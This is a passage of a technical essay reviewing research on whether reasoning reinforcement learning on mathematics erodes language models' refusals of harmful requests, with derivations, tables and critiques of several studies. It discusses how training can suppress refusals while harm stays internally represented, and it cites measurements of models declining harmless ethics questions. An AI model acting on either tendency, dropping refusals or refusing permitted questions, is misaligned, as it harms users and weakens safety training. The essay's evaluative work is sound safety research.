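By the same equation, a minority overtakes a majority when its extra reward exceeds β times the logarithm of the majority's initial lead. If trial and error earned a reward of 1 and algebra 0.9, perhaps because of a small bonus for short answers, trial and error would become more likely than algebra at any β below about 0.056. A weak penalty therefore favours the mode with the highest reward, even if another mode was more common at the start.

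The paper's title makes equal rewards sound worse than the mathematics shows them to be. GX-Chen and colleagues call a solution multimodal only if all the high-reward responses have a high probability, so a correct answer that starts out rare and stays just as rare counts as a failure. But refusals would survive if they stayed as common as they were at the start.

Training can lose more diversity than the optimum does. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one of the answers, usually 1, which the model already favoured.

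The optimum can't explain the runs that settled on 2, because it never reverses which of two equally rewarded answers is more probable. Unequal updates and chance differences in sampling are more likely causes. When GX-Chen and colleagues changed the rewards to compensate for the lower initial probability of some correct answers, many runs produced 1 and 2 about equally often.

### Which mode wins

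Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) show in *Echo Chamber* that training often does not simply make the starting model's most common response more common, which makes the outcome harder to predict. They trained small models from scratch on collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognizable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions in two styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and counted how often each format appeared.

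In almost every run, the model soon wrote nearly all its solutions in one format. A 150-million-parameter model trained on all three collections did so within one pass through the problems, at the same time as its largest gain in accuracy. The share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts fell slightly by the end of the run. A KL penalty ten times as strong preserved some solutions in ordinary language and prevented that fall, with similar accuracy on single attempts.

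The format that became dominant wasn't always the most common one at the start. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, yet TinyGSM became dominant. The rule from Sinha and colleagues allows for this if each format's reward is its average accuracy. Suppose 10% of the OpenMathInstruct1 solutions are correct, 40% of the TinyGSM solutions are, and none of the rest are. The average reward is then 0.174. The OpenMathInstruct1 logit changes by 0.62 × (0.10 − 0.174) = −0.046, and the TinyGSM logit changes by 0.28 × (0.40 − 0.174) = +0.063.

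Initial accuracy doesn't reliably predict which format will dominate either. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the model began with a similar mix of formats, and TinyGSM solutions were again more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 came to dominate and overall accuracy dropped. A 1-billion-parameter model settled on ordinary language, which at the start was its least common format and less accurate than TinyGSM. This may be because accuracy within a format changes during training, so a format that improves quickly can overtake one that starts ahead.

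These results make it harder to infer that refusals disappear because they are a minority. In *Echo Chamber*, minority formats sometimes vanished and sometimes took over, probably in large part because of the rewards they earned, and refusals of harmful requests earn no reward.

Training also doesn't always settle on one mode for every prompt. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forwards from the start or backwards from the result. Working forwards was easier on puzzles that gave the starting number and asked for the result, and working backwards was easier on puzzles that gave the result and asked for the starting number. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose between the methods at random and got about 80% of the simpler puzzles right.

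After GRPO on harder puzzles, the model matched the method to the puzzle and solved at least 95% of each kind. The share of solutions that used forward reasoning almost exactly matched the share of training puzzles suited to it, whether that was 50%, 75% or 90%.

The uncertainty over method on any one puzzle fell from 0.69 nats to nearly zero, but neither method disappeared. In the run with 90% forward puzzles, backward reasoning became rare overall but remained the usual response to the puzzles that called for it. Similarly, a well-behaved chat model seldom refuses overall but usually refuses harmful requests. If reasoning RL affected refusals in this way, lower entropy would mean that the model separated harmful from harmless prompts more cleanly.

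The comparison is limited, though, because rewards taught the model when to use each method, and even the most uneven mix included 10% backward puzzles. Krishnamurthy and colleagues do not report a run without backward puzzles, which would be the closest parallel to training on mathematics without harmful requests.

### Lost openings and lost abilities

When a response disappears from a model's samples, the model may have lost the ability to produce it or may just no longer begin it. Zhou and Li distinguished these possibilities using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution, and they grouped them into families by first number and operation, such as "4 ×".

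Qwen2.5-3B was trained with PPO, the algorithm from which GRPO derives, without a KL penalty. Between steps 50 and 275, single-attempt accuracy rose from 5% to 29%, but the share of all valid solutions that the model found in 320 attempts per problem fell from 34% to 11%. On the 58 problems that the model could solve at both steps, this share fell from 56% to 29%, so the loss was not limited to problems it could no longer solve.

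The change was concentrated at the beginning of each solution. Zhou and Li took valid solutions that their program had written and measured how likely the model was to produce each token at training steps 25 and 275. For tokens before the first operation, the log-probability dropped by 4.50 nats per token, making each token about 90 times less likely on average. For the rest of the solution, it dropped by only 0.28 nats per token, a factor of 1.3.

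The most informative test used 28 families that had each made up at least 5% of the model's attempts at step 50 but never appeared in 320 attempts at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied the opening, with words such as "Let me try: 4 ×", the step-275 model reached a valid solution in that family 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% at step 50 with the same help. The model no longer started these solutions on its own but could still finish them about as well as before, although the estimates are imprecise because there were so few families.

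This result doesn't extend to every rare response. On a separate set of problems, Zhou and Li examined 276 families that the trained model never started, whether or not they had once been common. When given the opening, the model completed only 8.7% of attempts. A mode that was once common seems much easier to revive than one that was always rare.

The distinction matters for refusal because writing a refusal takes little skill. A model that has stopped refusing a certain request can almost certainly still complete a sentence that begins "I'm sorry, but I can't". In ordinary use nobody supplies that opening, so the model still gives the harmful answer. But the distinction affects which fixes could work. If the model has only become less likely to start a refusal, changing its first few words might be enough. If it has become worse at recognizing harmful requests, making refusals more likely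 would also make it refuse harmless ones.

A lost habit can still be hard to restore through prompting or sampling. Asking the trained Countdown model to use a different method raised its coverage of valid solutions only from 11.1% to 12.5%. Sampling at higher temperatures, which makes unlikely tokens more likely, raised coverage to 19.4% at best, well below the 34% at step 50. Blending some of the model's layers with their earlier weights raised coverage to 15.2% with no loss of accuracy.

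The narrowing also appears with GRPO and on ordinary mathematics problems, though its size varies between models. In a public series of GRPO checkpoints on Countdown, entropy over the opening families fell from 1.59 to 0.76 nats. Zhou and Li measured entropy over the first calculation in each solution on six mathematics benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, it was 30% lower than in the base model for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 41% lower for the 14-billion-parameter version.

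OLMo-3 7B changed much less. Its developers applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, the stages in which chat models usually learn to refuse. Entropy over the first calculation was 1.19 nats after supervised fine-tuning, 1.27 after preference training and 1.14 after reinforcement learning, while accuracy rose at every stage. The earlier stages may have made the model's openings more robust, but the OLMo and Qwen models also differ in pretraining and reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

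## How could training on mathematics change refusals to prompts it never included?

Training on mathematics can change how a model responds to harmful requests because the model uses the same parameters for both. Models rarely refuse mathematics problems, so this training has almost no direct effect on refusal. Any sizeable effect must come through features that mathematics problems and harmful requests share.

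### How an update on one prompt moves another

The calculation uses log-odds. If a model refuses a prompt with probability h, the log-odds of refusal are:

x = ln(h ÷ (1 − h))

A refusal share of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a share of 0.9 has 2.2, and a share of 0.1 has −2.2.

In the first-order approximation that Bottman and Oblomkov use, which they credit to Ren and Sutherland (2025), one training step changes the log-odds on prompt j by:

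Δx_j ≈ η Σ P_i ⟨g_i, g_j⟩

The sum runs over the training prompts i in the batch, and j can be any prompt, including one outside the training set. The step size is η. P_i is the push from prompt i, meaning how strongly its group of rollouts favours refusing over answering. The gradient of the log-odds on prompt i is g_i. The inner product ⟨g_i, g_j⟩ is positive if the two prompts' gradients point in similar directions, zero if they are at right angles and negative if they point in opposing directions.

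Suppose a mathematics prompt has a push of −0.3, its inner product with a harmful prompt is 2, and the step size is 0.01. Training on the mathematics prompt then lowers the log-odds of refusing the harmful prompt by 0.006. An inner product of zero would produce no effect, and an inner product of −2 would make refusal more likely.

The approximation holds for one small step, but the gradients change over a long training run, and optimizers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter. Bottman and Oblomkov also treat the choice as binary and assume that the model makes it at the start of the response. This fits models that state their decision first, but a reasoning model may write hundreds of tokens before it refuses.

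### The push from refusals on mathematics problems

For a group of n rollouts, Bottman and Oblomkov derive the expected push:

expected P_i = (n − 1) h (1 − h) × reward gap

They use it for verdicts on computer programs and logic puzzles, but it applies to any two-way choice. For a mathematics problem, h can be the probability that the model replies "I cannot answer this". The reward gap is then the average reward for that reply minus the average reward for attempting an answer. That reply gets a reward of 0, so if attempts are correct half the time, the gap is −0.5.

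The factor h(1 − h) appears because a group of rollouts can shift the balance between refusing and answering only if it contains both. If all eight rollouts attempt an answer, their advantages add up to zero, so the group's net effect on that balance is exactly zero, although it may still reinforce one method of solution over another.

| Probability of refusing a mathematics problem | Chance of a refusal among eight rollouts | Expected push, as a multiple of the reward gap |
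|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 0.007 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 99.6% | 1.75 |

With a gap of −0.5, the push is −0.0035 when the model's refusal rate is 0.001 and −0.315 when the rate is 0.1. The small pushes all point the same way, so they add up over training. But if the rate stayed at 0.001, 6,400 groups would add up to only about −22, the same as 71 groups at a rate of 0.1. The total would be smaller still if the rate fell, because the push weakens as refusals become rarer.

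These figures leave out standard GRPO's division of advantages by the standard deviation. If one rollout refuses and the other seven are correct, that division changes the refusal's advantage from −0.875 to −2.65. At a refusal rate of 0.001, the average push against refusing is still small, because more than 99% of groups contain no refusal.

If a model almost never refuses mathematics problems, its refusals there can't account for much of a change in how it responds to harmful prompts. But a rollout involves more than the choice to refuse or answer. Most of its tokens are mathematical working, and the updates from those tokens also have inner products with the gradient on the harmful prompt. Bottman and Oblomkov omit the corresponding terms in their own tasks because they expect them to have little effect, but in ordinary reasoning RL these terms make up nearly the whole update.

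### A shared shift or a shared sharpening

Updates can spread between prompts in ways that have opposite effects on refusal. A simplified model with two shared parameters shows the difference. Suppose the log-odds of refusing prompt j are:

x_j = a u_j + b

Here, u_j depends on the prompt, b is a general tendency to refuse, and a is a general level of confidence that also scales the model's other choices, including those in mathematics.

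If training lowers b, the log-odds of refusal fall by the same amount on every prompt. For example, if training reduces a model's refusal rate on mathematics problems from 10% to 1%, the log-odds fall by 2.4. The same drop on a harmful prompt would reduce a refusal rate of 95% to 63%.

If b is zero and training raises a, the log-odds keep their sign and move further from zero. This is the sharpening formula from the previous section, since raising two probabilities to a power and rescaling them multiplies their log-odds by that power. Training raises a if it mostly rewards choices the model already favours, and entropy falls under the same condition.

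| Refusal share before | After a shift of −2.4 in log-odds | After sharpening, with log-odds doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.997 |

Only the increase in a corresponds to the hypothesis that entropy collapse suppresses minority modes. A shift in b can remove refusals whether or not they are a minority, and it doesn't require entropy to fall. On the harmful prompt that the model refused 95% of the time, the shift lowers the refusal rate to 63%, which raises the uncertainty over whether the model will refuse from 0.20 to 0.66 nats.

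Knowing which prompts lose refusals would help distinguish sharpening from a shift toward compliance. Sharpening between refusal and compliance would make refusals rarer on prompts the model rarely refused and more common on prompts it usually refused. If the model refuses less often on prompts it used to refuse 95% of the time, a shift is a better explanation.

The test isn't perfect, because a model can also concentrate on one way of complying. Suppose its response to a harmful prompt begins with "I" (leading to a refusal) with probability 0.6, or with "To" or "Let's" (leading to compliance) with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. If training on mathematics raises the logit of "To" by 1 everywhere and lowers that of "Let's" by 1, the refusal share drops to 0.41, even though refusal was the majority response and the logit of "I" didn't change. If "To" had started at 0.1 and "Let's" at 0.3, the same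 training would have raised the refusal share slightly, to 0.61.

### "I don't know" as a carrier

The best-documented change that might carry over from mathematics to refusals is a drop in "I don't know" replies. Shi and colleagues included an instruction with every question inviting the model to reply this way if it didn't know the answer. The instruction probably made these replies common enough for training to sample and discourage them, since they received no reward on answerable problems.

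After PPO training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 8% of a set of unanswerable word problems, down from 30%. The effect extended beyond mathematics, as all four models in the study became less likely to abstain on SelfAware, a set of unanswerable factual questions such as where all the aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 9% of these questions after training.

Training on mathematics can also make models abstain more often on other kinds of questions. After the modified training that rewarded abstention on unanswerable mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of the SelfAware questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 70%, compared with 1% after standard training. Neither model had trained on unanswerable factual questions.

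This is good evidence that a reward on mathematics can change a type of response in another subject, but much weaker evidence about harmful requests. The factual questions required the same reply as the mathematics problems and invited it in the same way, so the shared wording could explain why the effect transferred. A refusal of a request for malware uses different words and depends on recognizing harm rather than missing information.

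If abstention and refusal share features, the models that learned to abstain should also refuse harmful requests more often, and perhaps harmless ones too. Shi and colleagues did not test either prediction.

### How strongly can two kinds of prompt be linked?

Bottman and Oblomkov measured how closely gradients align in a task where a model judges whether a Python function is correct or buggy. They divided the average inner product between the gradients for a correct program and a buggy one by the average for two buggy programs. A ratio of 0 would mean that training on correct programs has no effect on verdicts about buggy ones, and a ratio of 1 would mean it has as much effect as training on other buggy programs. The ratio was 0.89 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and 0.99 for Phi-3.5-mini.

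In a separate run, Bottman and Oblomkov trained the coding model only on buggy programs, with rewards that favoured the verdict "buggy". The share of correct programs that the model judged correct fell from 80% before training to 42% after 10 steps, 2% after 20 and 0% after 30. When the training set also included correct programs, with the same payoffs, the share was 97% after 100 steps. Each result comes from a single run.

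The experiment shows how completely training can change a model's responses to prompts it was not trained on. But correct and buggy programs appear in the same prompt format and call for one of the same two verdicts, so a strong link between them is unsurprising. A competition problem and a request for malware have far less in common. Bottman and Oblomkov also cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning updates for different tasks can be nearly orthogonal (at right angles). Zhu and colleagues measured this on LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that developers train instead of the full model.

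If the updates for mathematics were exactly orthogonal to the gradient of refusal, they would not change refusals, to a first approximation, but nearly orthogonal updates still could. Suppose the link between mathematics and harmful prompts is a tenth as strong as the link among mathematics prompts. A shift of −2.4 on mathematics would then come with a shift of −0.24 on harmful prompts, which would reduce a refusal share of 0.95 only to 0.94 but a share of 0.30 to 0.25. A small effect would therefore matter more on borderline prompts, which a model refuses only some of the time.

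Without a full training run, researchers could estimate how training on mathematics affects refusals. They would take the update from a batch of mathematics problems and calculate its inner product with the gradient of the probability of refusal on a set of harmful prompts. The sign would indicate whether the update makes refusal more or less likely. Repeating the calculation at later checkpoints would show whether the effect changes.

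A model can change its responses without losing the underlying distinction. In a logic task, Bottman and Oblomkov asked models whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. Under some reward schemes, training made the models answer that nearly every statement followed. Before this training, the researchers had fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to distinguish statements that followed from those that didn't.

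In ten models that collapsed in this way, the probe still gave the higher score to the statement that followed in 92% to 99% of comparisons with one that didn't. But at its original cutoff, it misclassified 55% to 98% of the statements that didn't follow, because their scores had moved towards those of the statements that did. A safety-trained model might likewise still represent a request as harmful but no longer refuse it, though these experiments did not include harmful requests.

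### Does lower entropy spread to other prompts?

For entropy collapse itself to affect refusals, the model must also become more confident on prompts outside the training set. The best evidence that this happens comes from difficult mathematics problems. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested two small Qwen models before and after reasoning RL on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They sampled 256 responses to each question, grouped them by final answer, and calculated the entropy of the answers.

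This measure ignores wording, so it is closer to uncertainty over response modes than ordinary token entropy is. It fell at every difficulty level, including on questions the original model never or almost never solved.

The hardest questions could contribute little or nothing to training. If a model solves a question in none of 256 attempts, a training group of eight or ten rollouts will almost always be entirely wrong and have no effect. The model's answers to these questions still agreed more after training, usually on a wrong answer, so the increase must have come mainly from updates on other questions.

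For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, Kim and colleagues used a different prompt format after training, which could have affected the comparison. The 3-billion-parameter model, which they trained themselves, showed the same pattern.

They also argue that training makes rare correct answers rarer, which would closely parallel the loss of rare refusals. The evidence for this is weaker. Of the test questions that the smaller model originally solved one to four times in 256 attempts, it never solved 16.7% after training. But a model whose true success rate stays at 1 in 256 has a 37% probability of no successes in a new set of 256 attempts. At 4 in 256, the probability is 2%. Chance could therefore explain much of the apparent loss.

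*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* reports a wider spread, though with a less direct measure. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems reduced its entropy on prompts from both AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and IF-Eval, a benchmark that tests whether a model follows instructions. Entropy fell further on the AIME prompts, and levelled off on both sets. Adding an entropy bonus during training helped to maintain entropy.

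This was prompt entropy, the model's uncertainty about each next token in the prompt. Response entropy is its uncertainty about the tokens it generates. A model could get better at predicting the wording of an instruction without becoming more certain how to respond to it. In the same paper, prompt entropy was almost uncorrelated with accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks (average rank correlation 0.07). Prompt entropy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how a model chooses between refusing and complying.

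The benchmark scores in *Revisiting Entropy* give some indication of how responses changed outside mathematics. The table shows the model's single-attempt success rate on IF-Eval and the share of prompts it succeeded on at least once in 64 attempts.

| Training on mathematics | Final policy entropy (nats) | IF-Eval success per attempt | IF-Eval success at least once in 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 22.7% | 80.5% |
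| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 30.2% | 72.9% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 29.8% | 70.4% |
| GRPO with a higher upper clipping limit | 0.539 | 31.4% | 66.2% |
| Only tokens with zero or negative advantages | 0.884 | 33.7% | 62.1% |

Every run raised the success rate per attempt but reduced the range of prompts on which the model could succeed at all. We would expect this if the model had lost some responses it used to give occasionally. But that range shrank more in the two runs that ended with high entropy than in the two ordinary GRPO runs, where entropy fell, so low entropy on the training problems can't be the main reason these runs differ.

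The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of prompt. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, ordinary GRPO increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts from 30.2% to between 33.5% and 34.6%. These scores also measure success rather than variety, so a score can fall because the model has become worse at the task, even if its responses are as varied as before.

A general rise in confidence is still plausible. After GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher probabilities to both its correct and its wrong responses, and the gap between them narrowed. An entropy bonus reduced this overconfidence, and an entropy penalty made it worse. But neither *Revisiting Entropy* nor Kim and colleagues tested harmful prompts, and they trained mainly base models, which had not learned to refuse. Their results support the idea that confidence spreads to other mathematics problems and perhaps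 beyond, but they can't show whether a safety-trained model becomes more confident in refusing or in complying.

To find out whether training on mathematics changes refusals, researchers would need to sample many responses to each harmful prompt before and after the training and compare how often the model refuses.

### What a KL penalty can reach

Developers compute the KL penalty on the training prompts, so if those are all mathematics problems, the penalty doesn't include changes in the model's responses to harmful requests. It can still limit those changes indirectly, because it restricts changes to the shared parameters that affect responses to mathematics problems, but it doesn't restrict parameter changes that affect only responses to other prompts.

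Even a change that affects both kinds of prompt can incur almost no KL penalty. Suppose a model refuses mathematics problems with probability 0.001 and a certain harmful request with probability 0.9. Lowering the log-odds of refusal by 2.3 on both would reduce these probabilities to 0.0001 and 0.47. The KL divergence for the choice between refusing and answering would be about 0.0007 nats on the mathematics problems and 0.57 nats on the harmful request. The penalty would include only the 0.0007 nats, multiplied by its strength, β, because training uses only the mathematics problems.

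In the run on buggy programs, Bottman and Oblomkov used a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the model still learned to reject every correct program. A stronger penalty might have slowed this change, because the gradients for correct and buggy programs were closely aligned. The gradients for mathematics and harmful requests could be much less aligned, and a stronger penalty would then mainly slow the learning of mathematics. To penalize a loss of refusals directly, developers would also have to compute the KL divergence on harmful prompts.

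## Do refusal rates fall after reasoning RL?

Published comparisons do not show a large or general fall in refusals after reasoning RL, but they measure refusals only indirectly. In the most direct study, three RL runs on safety-trained models raised the rate of harmful responses by 0.6 to 4.0 percentage points, compared with 15 to 34 points for supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

A fair test compares the same model immediately before and after reasoning RL. Many public reasoning models have also had supervised fine-tuning, which could account for most of any change in refusals.

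### Harmful responses before and after training

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* compares six Qwen2.5 models trained with reasoning RL, five on mathematics and one on code, with the models they started from. Two of the four starting models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The other two, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, are base models. The study also tests two models that other developers made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning.

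Each model responded to 1,418 prompts from five sets:

- I-BeaverTails: 1,000 varied harmful prompts
- I-CoNa: 178 instructions to produce hate speech
- I-PhysicalSafety: 100 unsafe instructions about physical safety
- Q-Harm: 100 harmful questions
- I-Controversial: 40 prompts on polarizing topics such as immigration

One automatic judge scored each response for harmfulness from 0 to 4. A second, a classifier from the HarmBench safety benchmark, labeled each response as harmful or not, and the harmful-response rate is the share labeled harmful.

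On average, the rate fell by 0.032 after reasoning RL (95% confidence interval for the change, −0.041 to −0.023) and rose by 0.2475 after supervised fine-tuning. The average harmfulness score hardly changed after reasoning RL (−0.019) but rose by 0.828 after supervised fine-tuning. The study concludes that reasoning RL preserves safety.

The average hides an important difference between the models. Weighting the published rates by the number of prompts in each set gives these totals, with changes calculated before rounding:

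| Starting model | Training | Harmful responses before | After | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Code, GRPO | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
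| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |

The whole decrease in harmful responses comes from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with no refusal training for RL to undo. In the other four runs, the rate of harmful responses rose by an average of 2.4 points.

The clearest increase was on I-BeaverTails, where the rate for the 32-billion-parameter instruct model rose from 0.099 to 0.157. The difference is almost four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the same prompts, the rate for Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 0.626 to 0.38 after training with REINFORCE++, another reinforcement learning algorithm. The rate for the 7-billion-parameter instruct model rose from 0.143 to 0.171 after training on mathematics, but this could be due to chance.

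The study tested only whether harmfulness rose on average across all the runs, so the result does not rule out these increases. In that average, the large decreases in one base model outweigh the smaller increases elsewhere.

Even so, reasoning RL raised the harmful-response rate much less than supervised fine-tuning did. The overall rate was 13.8% after reasoning RL, compared with 25.0% and 44.1% for the two fine-tuned models, all trained from the same 32-billion-parameter instruct model.

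But reasoning RL also changed this model's math performance much less than fine-tuning did. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 13.3% to 16.7%, or one more correct answer out of 30, while the fine-tuned models scored 60.0% and 53.3%. The 7-billion-parameter instruct model's MATH500 score fell slightly after reasoning RL, from 77.2% to 76.2%. The study used early stopping, so these runs may not show how longer training affects refusals. It reports no entropy measurements, and the runs may not have reached entropy collapse.

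### Could sharpening explain the increase?

The 32-billion-parameter model gave harmful responses to about a tenth of the I-BeaverTails prompts before training. If refusing and complying were its only modes, sharpening would make harmful responses more common only on prompts where most responses were already harmful.

That limits how much of the increase sharpening could explain. On a prompt with a harmful share of at least 0.5, the share can rise by at most 0.5. For sharpening to explain the whole increase of 58 harmful responses per 1,000 prompts, there would have to be at least 116 such prompts. Their average harmful share before training could have been no more than about 0.63, because the model gave only 99 harmful responses in total before training.

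The model would need to have been almost as likely to refuse as to comply on more than a tenth of the prompts. This is possible, but a general shift towards compliance is a simpler explanation because it could also affect prompts that the model usually refused. The published standard errors match one response per prompt, which isn't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Harmfulness is not the opposite of refusal

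A response can be harmless without being a refusal. The HarmBench classifier does not count vague or very short responses as harmful, and it counts responses to requests involving programming as harmful only if they contain actual code. A model that tries to comply but writes something useless can therefore get the same result as a model that refuses.

In the REINFORCE++ run, the harmful-response rate on I-BeaverTails fell by more than a third, but the average harmfulness score fell only from 2.90 to 2.76, possibly because the model was still complying but in less detail. In the coding run, the harmful-response rate on I-BeaverTails barely changed, but the average score fell from 1.45 to 1.20. Neither result shows how often the model refused.

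The study is also inconsistent about the REINFORCE++ run's starting model. Its list of models and its description of the experiment give Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but its table of mathematics scores lists the run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The table is probably wrong. If it were right, harmful responses in this run would have risen from 14.5% to 39.4%, and the average change over all six runs would be an increase of 4.3 points.

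The study could also have missed a drop in how often the model opens with an apology, because it began every response with "Let's think step by step". Zhou and Li found that reinforcement learning mostly affected how solutions began, and refusals also tend to begin in the first few words.

The study used the same phrase during its training runs, where a mathematical solution always followed. The phrase might therefore have become a cue to solve the problem, which would make harmful responses more common in the test than in ordinary use. Removing it changed the harmfulness scores of the 32-billion-parameter model, so the exact results depend on whether the test includes the phrase.

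The study also varied the sampling temperature for the trained 32-billion-parameter model from 0.6 to 1.0, and harmfulness scores did not increase. A higher temperature should bring back some refusals if sharpening had hidden them, but it could also lower the score by making harmful responses less coherent.

### What the safety theorem assumes

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* also gives a theoretical reason to expect reasoning RL to preserve safety. In its theory, the language model first chooses one of several paths, or general patterns of response, and then writes the words. For a given prompt, path r has a probability g(r) of earning the reward and s(r) of being safe.

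The theorem assumes that training reaches the best possible policy under a KL penalty of strength β. This is the same optimum that GX-Chen and colleagues analyse, applied to paths instead of individual responses. Each path's original probability is multiplied by a weight:

w(r) = exp(g(r) ÷ β)

The results are then rescaled to add up to 1. The average safety after training is therefore:

safety after = E[s w] ÷ E[w]

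Both averages use the path probabilities of the reference model. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so E[s w] = E[s] E[w] + Cov(s, w). Subtracting the original safety, E[s], gives:

safety after − safety before = Cov(s, w) ÷ E[w]

The study presents the size of the right-hand side as an upper bound on the change in safety, but its proof shows that the two are equal. If a path's safety is independent of its chance of reward, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

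Independence is a reasonable assumption when no response to a prompt can earn a reward, because every path then has the same weight. It can fail on prompts that are both harmful and checkable. Suppose a coding problem asks for a program that breaks into password-protected files. A model refuses half the time, which never earns a reward, and 1% of its attempts succeed. With β = 0.001, the value in the 32-billion-parameter run, the weight on complying is e^10, or about 22,000, times the weight on refusing. At the optimum, the model refuses about once in 22,000 responses.

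The study gives another bound for cases like this, based on the chi-squared divergence between the new policy and the reference model:

change in safety ≤ √χ²

This bound can be too loose to be useful. If training raises the total probability of one group of paths from 0.1 to nearly 1 without changing their relative probabilities, the divergence is about 9. The bound on the change in safety is then 3, but safety is a probability, so it can't change by more than 1.

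The assumption that the policy is optimal is also doubtful. At β = 0.0001, the value used in the study's 7-billion-parameter runs, an optimal policy would solve almost every training problem that the reference model had any realistic chance of answering correctly. Early stopping is meant to end training before that point.

The results also give little support to the idea that different algorithms reach the same optimum. According to the study, GRPO and REINFORCE++ should therefore have similar effects on safety. The harmfulness scores after the two runs from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were close, but the harmful-response rates on I-BeaverTails were 0.526 after GRPO and 0.38 after REINFORCE++. At least one run probably did not reach the optimum, although the runs came from different developers and may have differed in other ways.

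The most serious problem with applying the theorem to ordinary harmful requests is that the training data does not include them. The proof derives the best policy separately for each training prompt, so it does not account for how updates affect other prompts through shared parameters. The theorem describes when idealized training would preserve safety, but does not show that training on mathematics preserves refusals.

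### When declining becomes more common

A rare response appears to become more common after reasoning RL in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares five instruct models with reasoning models made by reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning or distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Their most striking safety result, a fall from 80% to 20% on adversarial harmful requests, compares instruct models with distilled models and does not include the reinforcement learning group.

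For that group, they counted how often models declined two other kinds of question. The first was about whether an everyday action, such as telling a frightened child that the dentist would hurt, was morally wrong. The second was about news from after the models' training data ended, which a model often has good reason not to answer.

On the ethics questions, the instruct models declined an average of 0.52% of the time and the reinforcement learning models 15.77%. On the news questions, the average fell from 24.52% to 16.66%. These averages suggest that reasoning RL doesn't simply remove every rare response, since declining an ethics question was very rare at first and became more common.

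But one model accounts for almost all of the increase. DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview declined 46.4% of the ethics questions, while the other two models in the group, both from the Qwen3 family, declined 0.2% and 0.7%.

The size of the fall on the news questions also depends on which models are compared. The 24.52% average covers all five instruct models, but only two of them were baselines for the reinforcement learning group. If each reasoning model is compared with its own baseline, the starting average is 20.1% and the fall is 3.5 points instead of 7.9. One of the three reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, declined more often than its baseline.

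### Reinforcement learning or distillation?

Even the matched comparison may not isolate reinforcement learning. Kini and colleagues compare DeepScaleR with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but its results are much closer to those of a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Measure | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Distilled model | DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ethics questions declined | 0.0% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
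| Long ethics questions declined | 0.2% | 89.2% | 85.4% |
| Post-cutoff news questions declined | 29.1% | 13.5% | 13.9% |
| Average toxicity score, neutral instructions | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |

The similarity suggests that DeepScaleR's developers applied reinforcement learning to this distilled model. If so, distillation explains nearly all of the difference from the instruct model.

It would also explain the toxicity result. The distilled model had almost the same toxicity as DeepScaleR and DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview, a model trained on code. Kini and colleagues nevertheless attribute the result to reinforcement learning. They argue that training on mathematics could not be the cause, because DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview and DeepScaleR had about the same toxicity.

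If DeepScaleR did start from the distilled model, reinforcement learning made it slightly less likely to decline. Kini and colleagues tested both models on the ethics questions in eight ways, combining short or long questions, ordinary or jailbreak instructions, and zero or five examples. DeepScaleR declined less often than the distilled model in all eight tests, by 3 to 11 percentage points.

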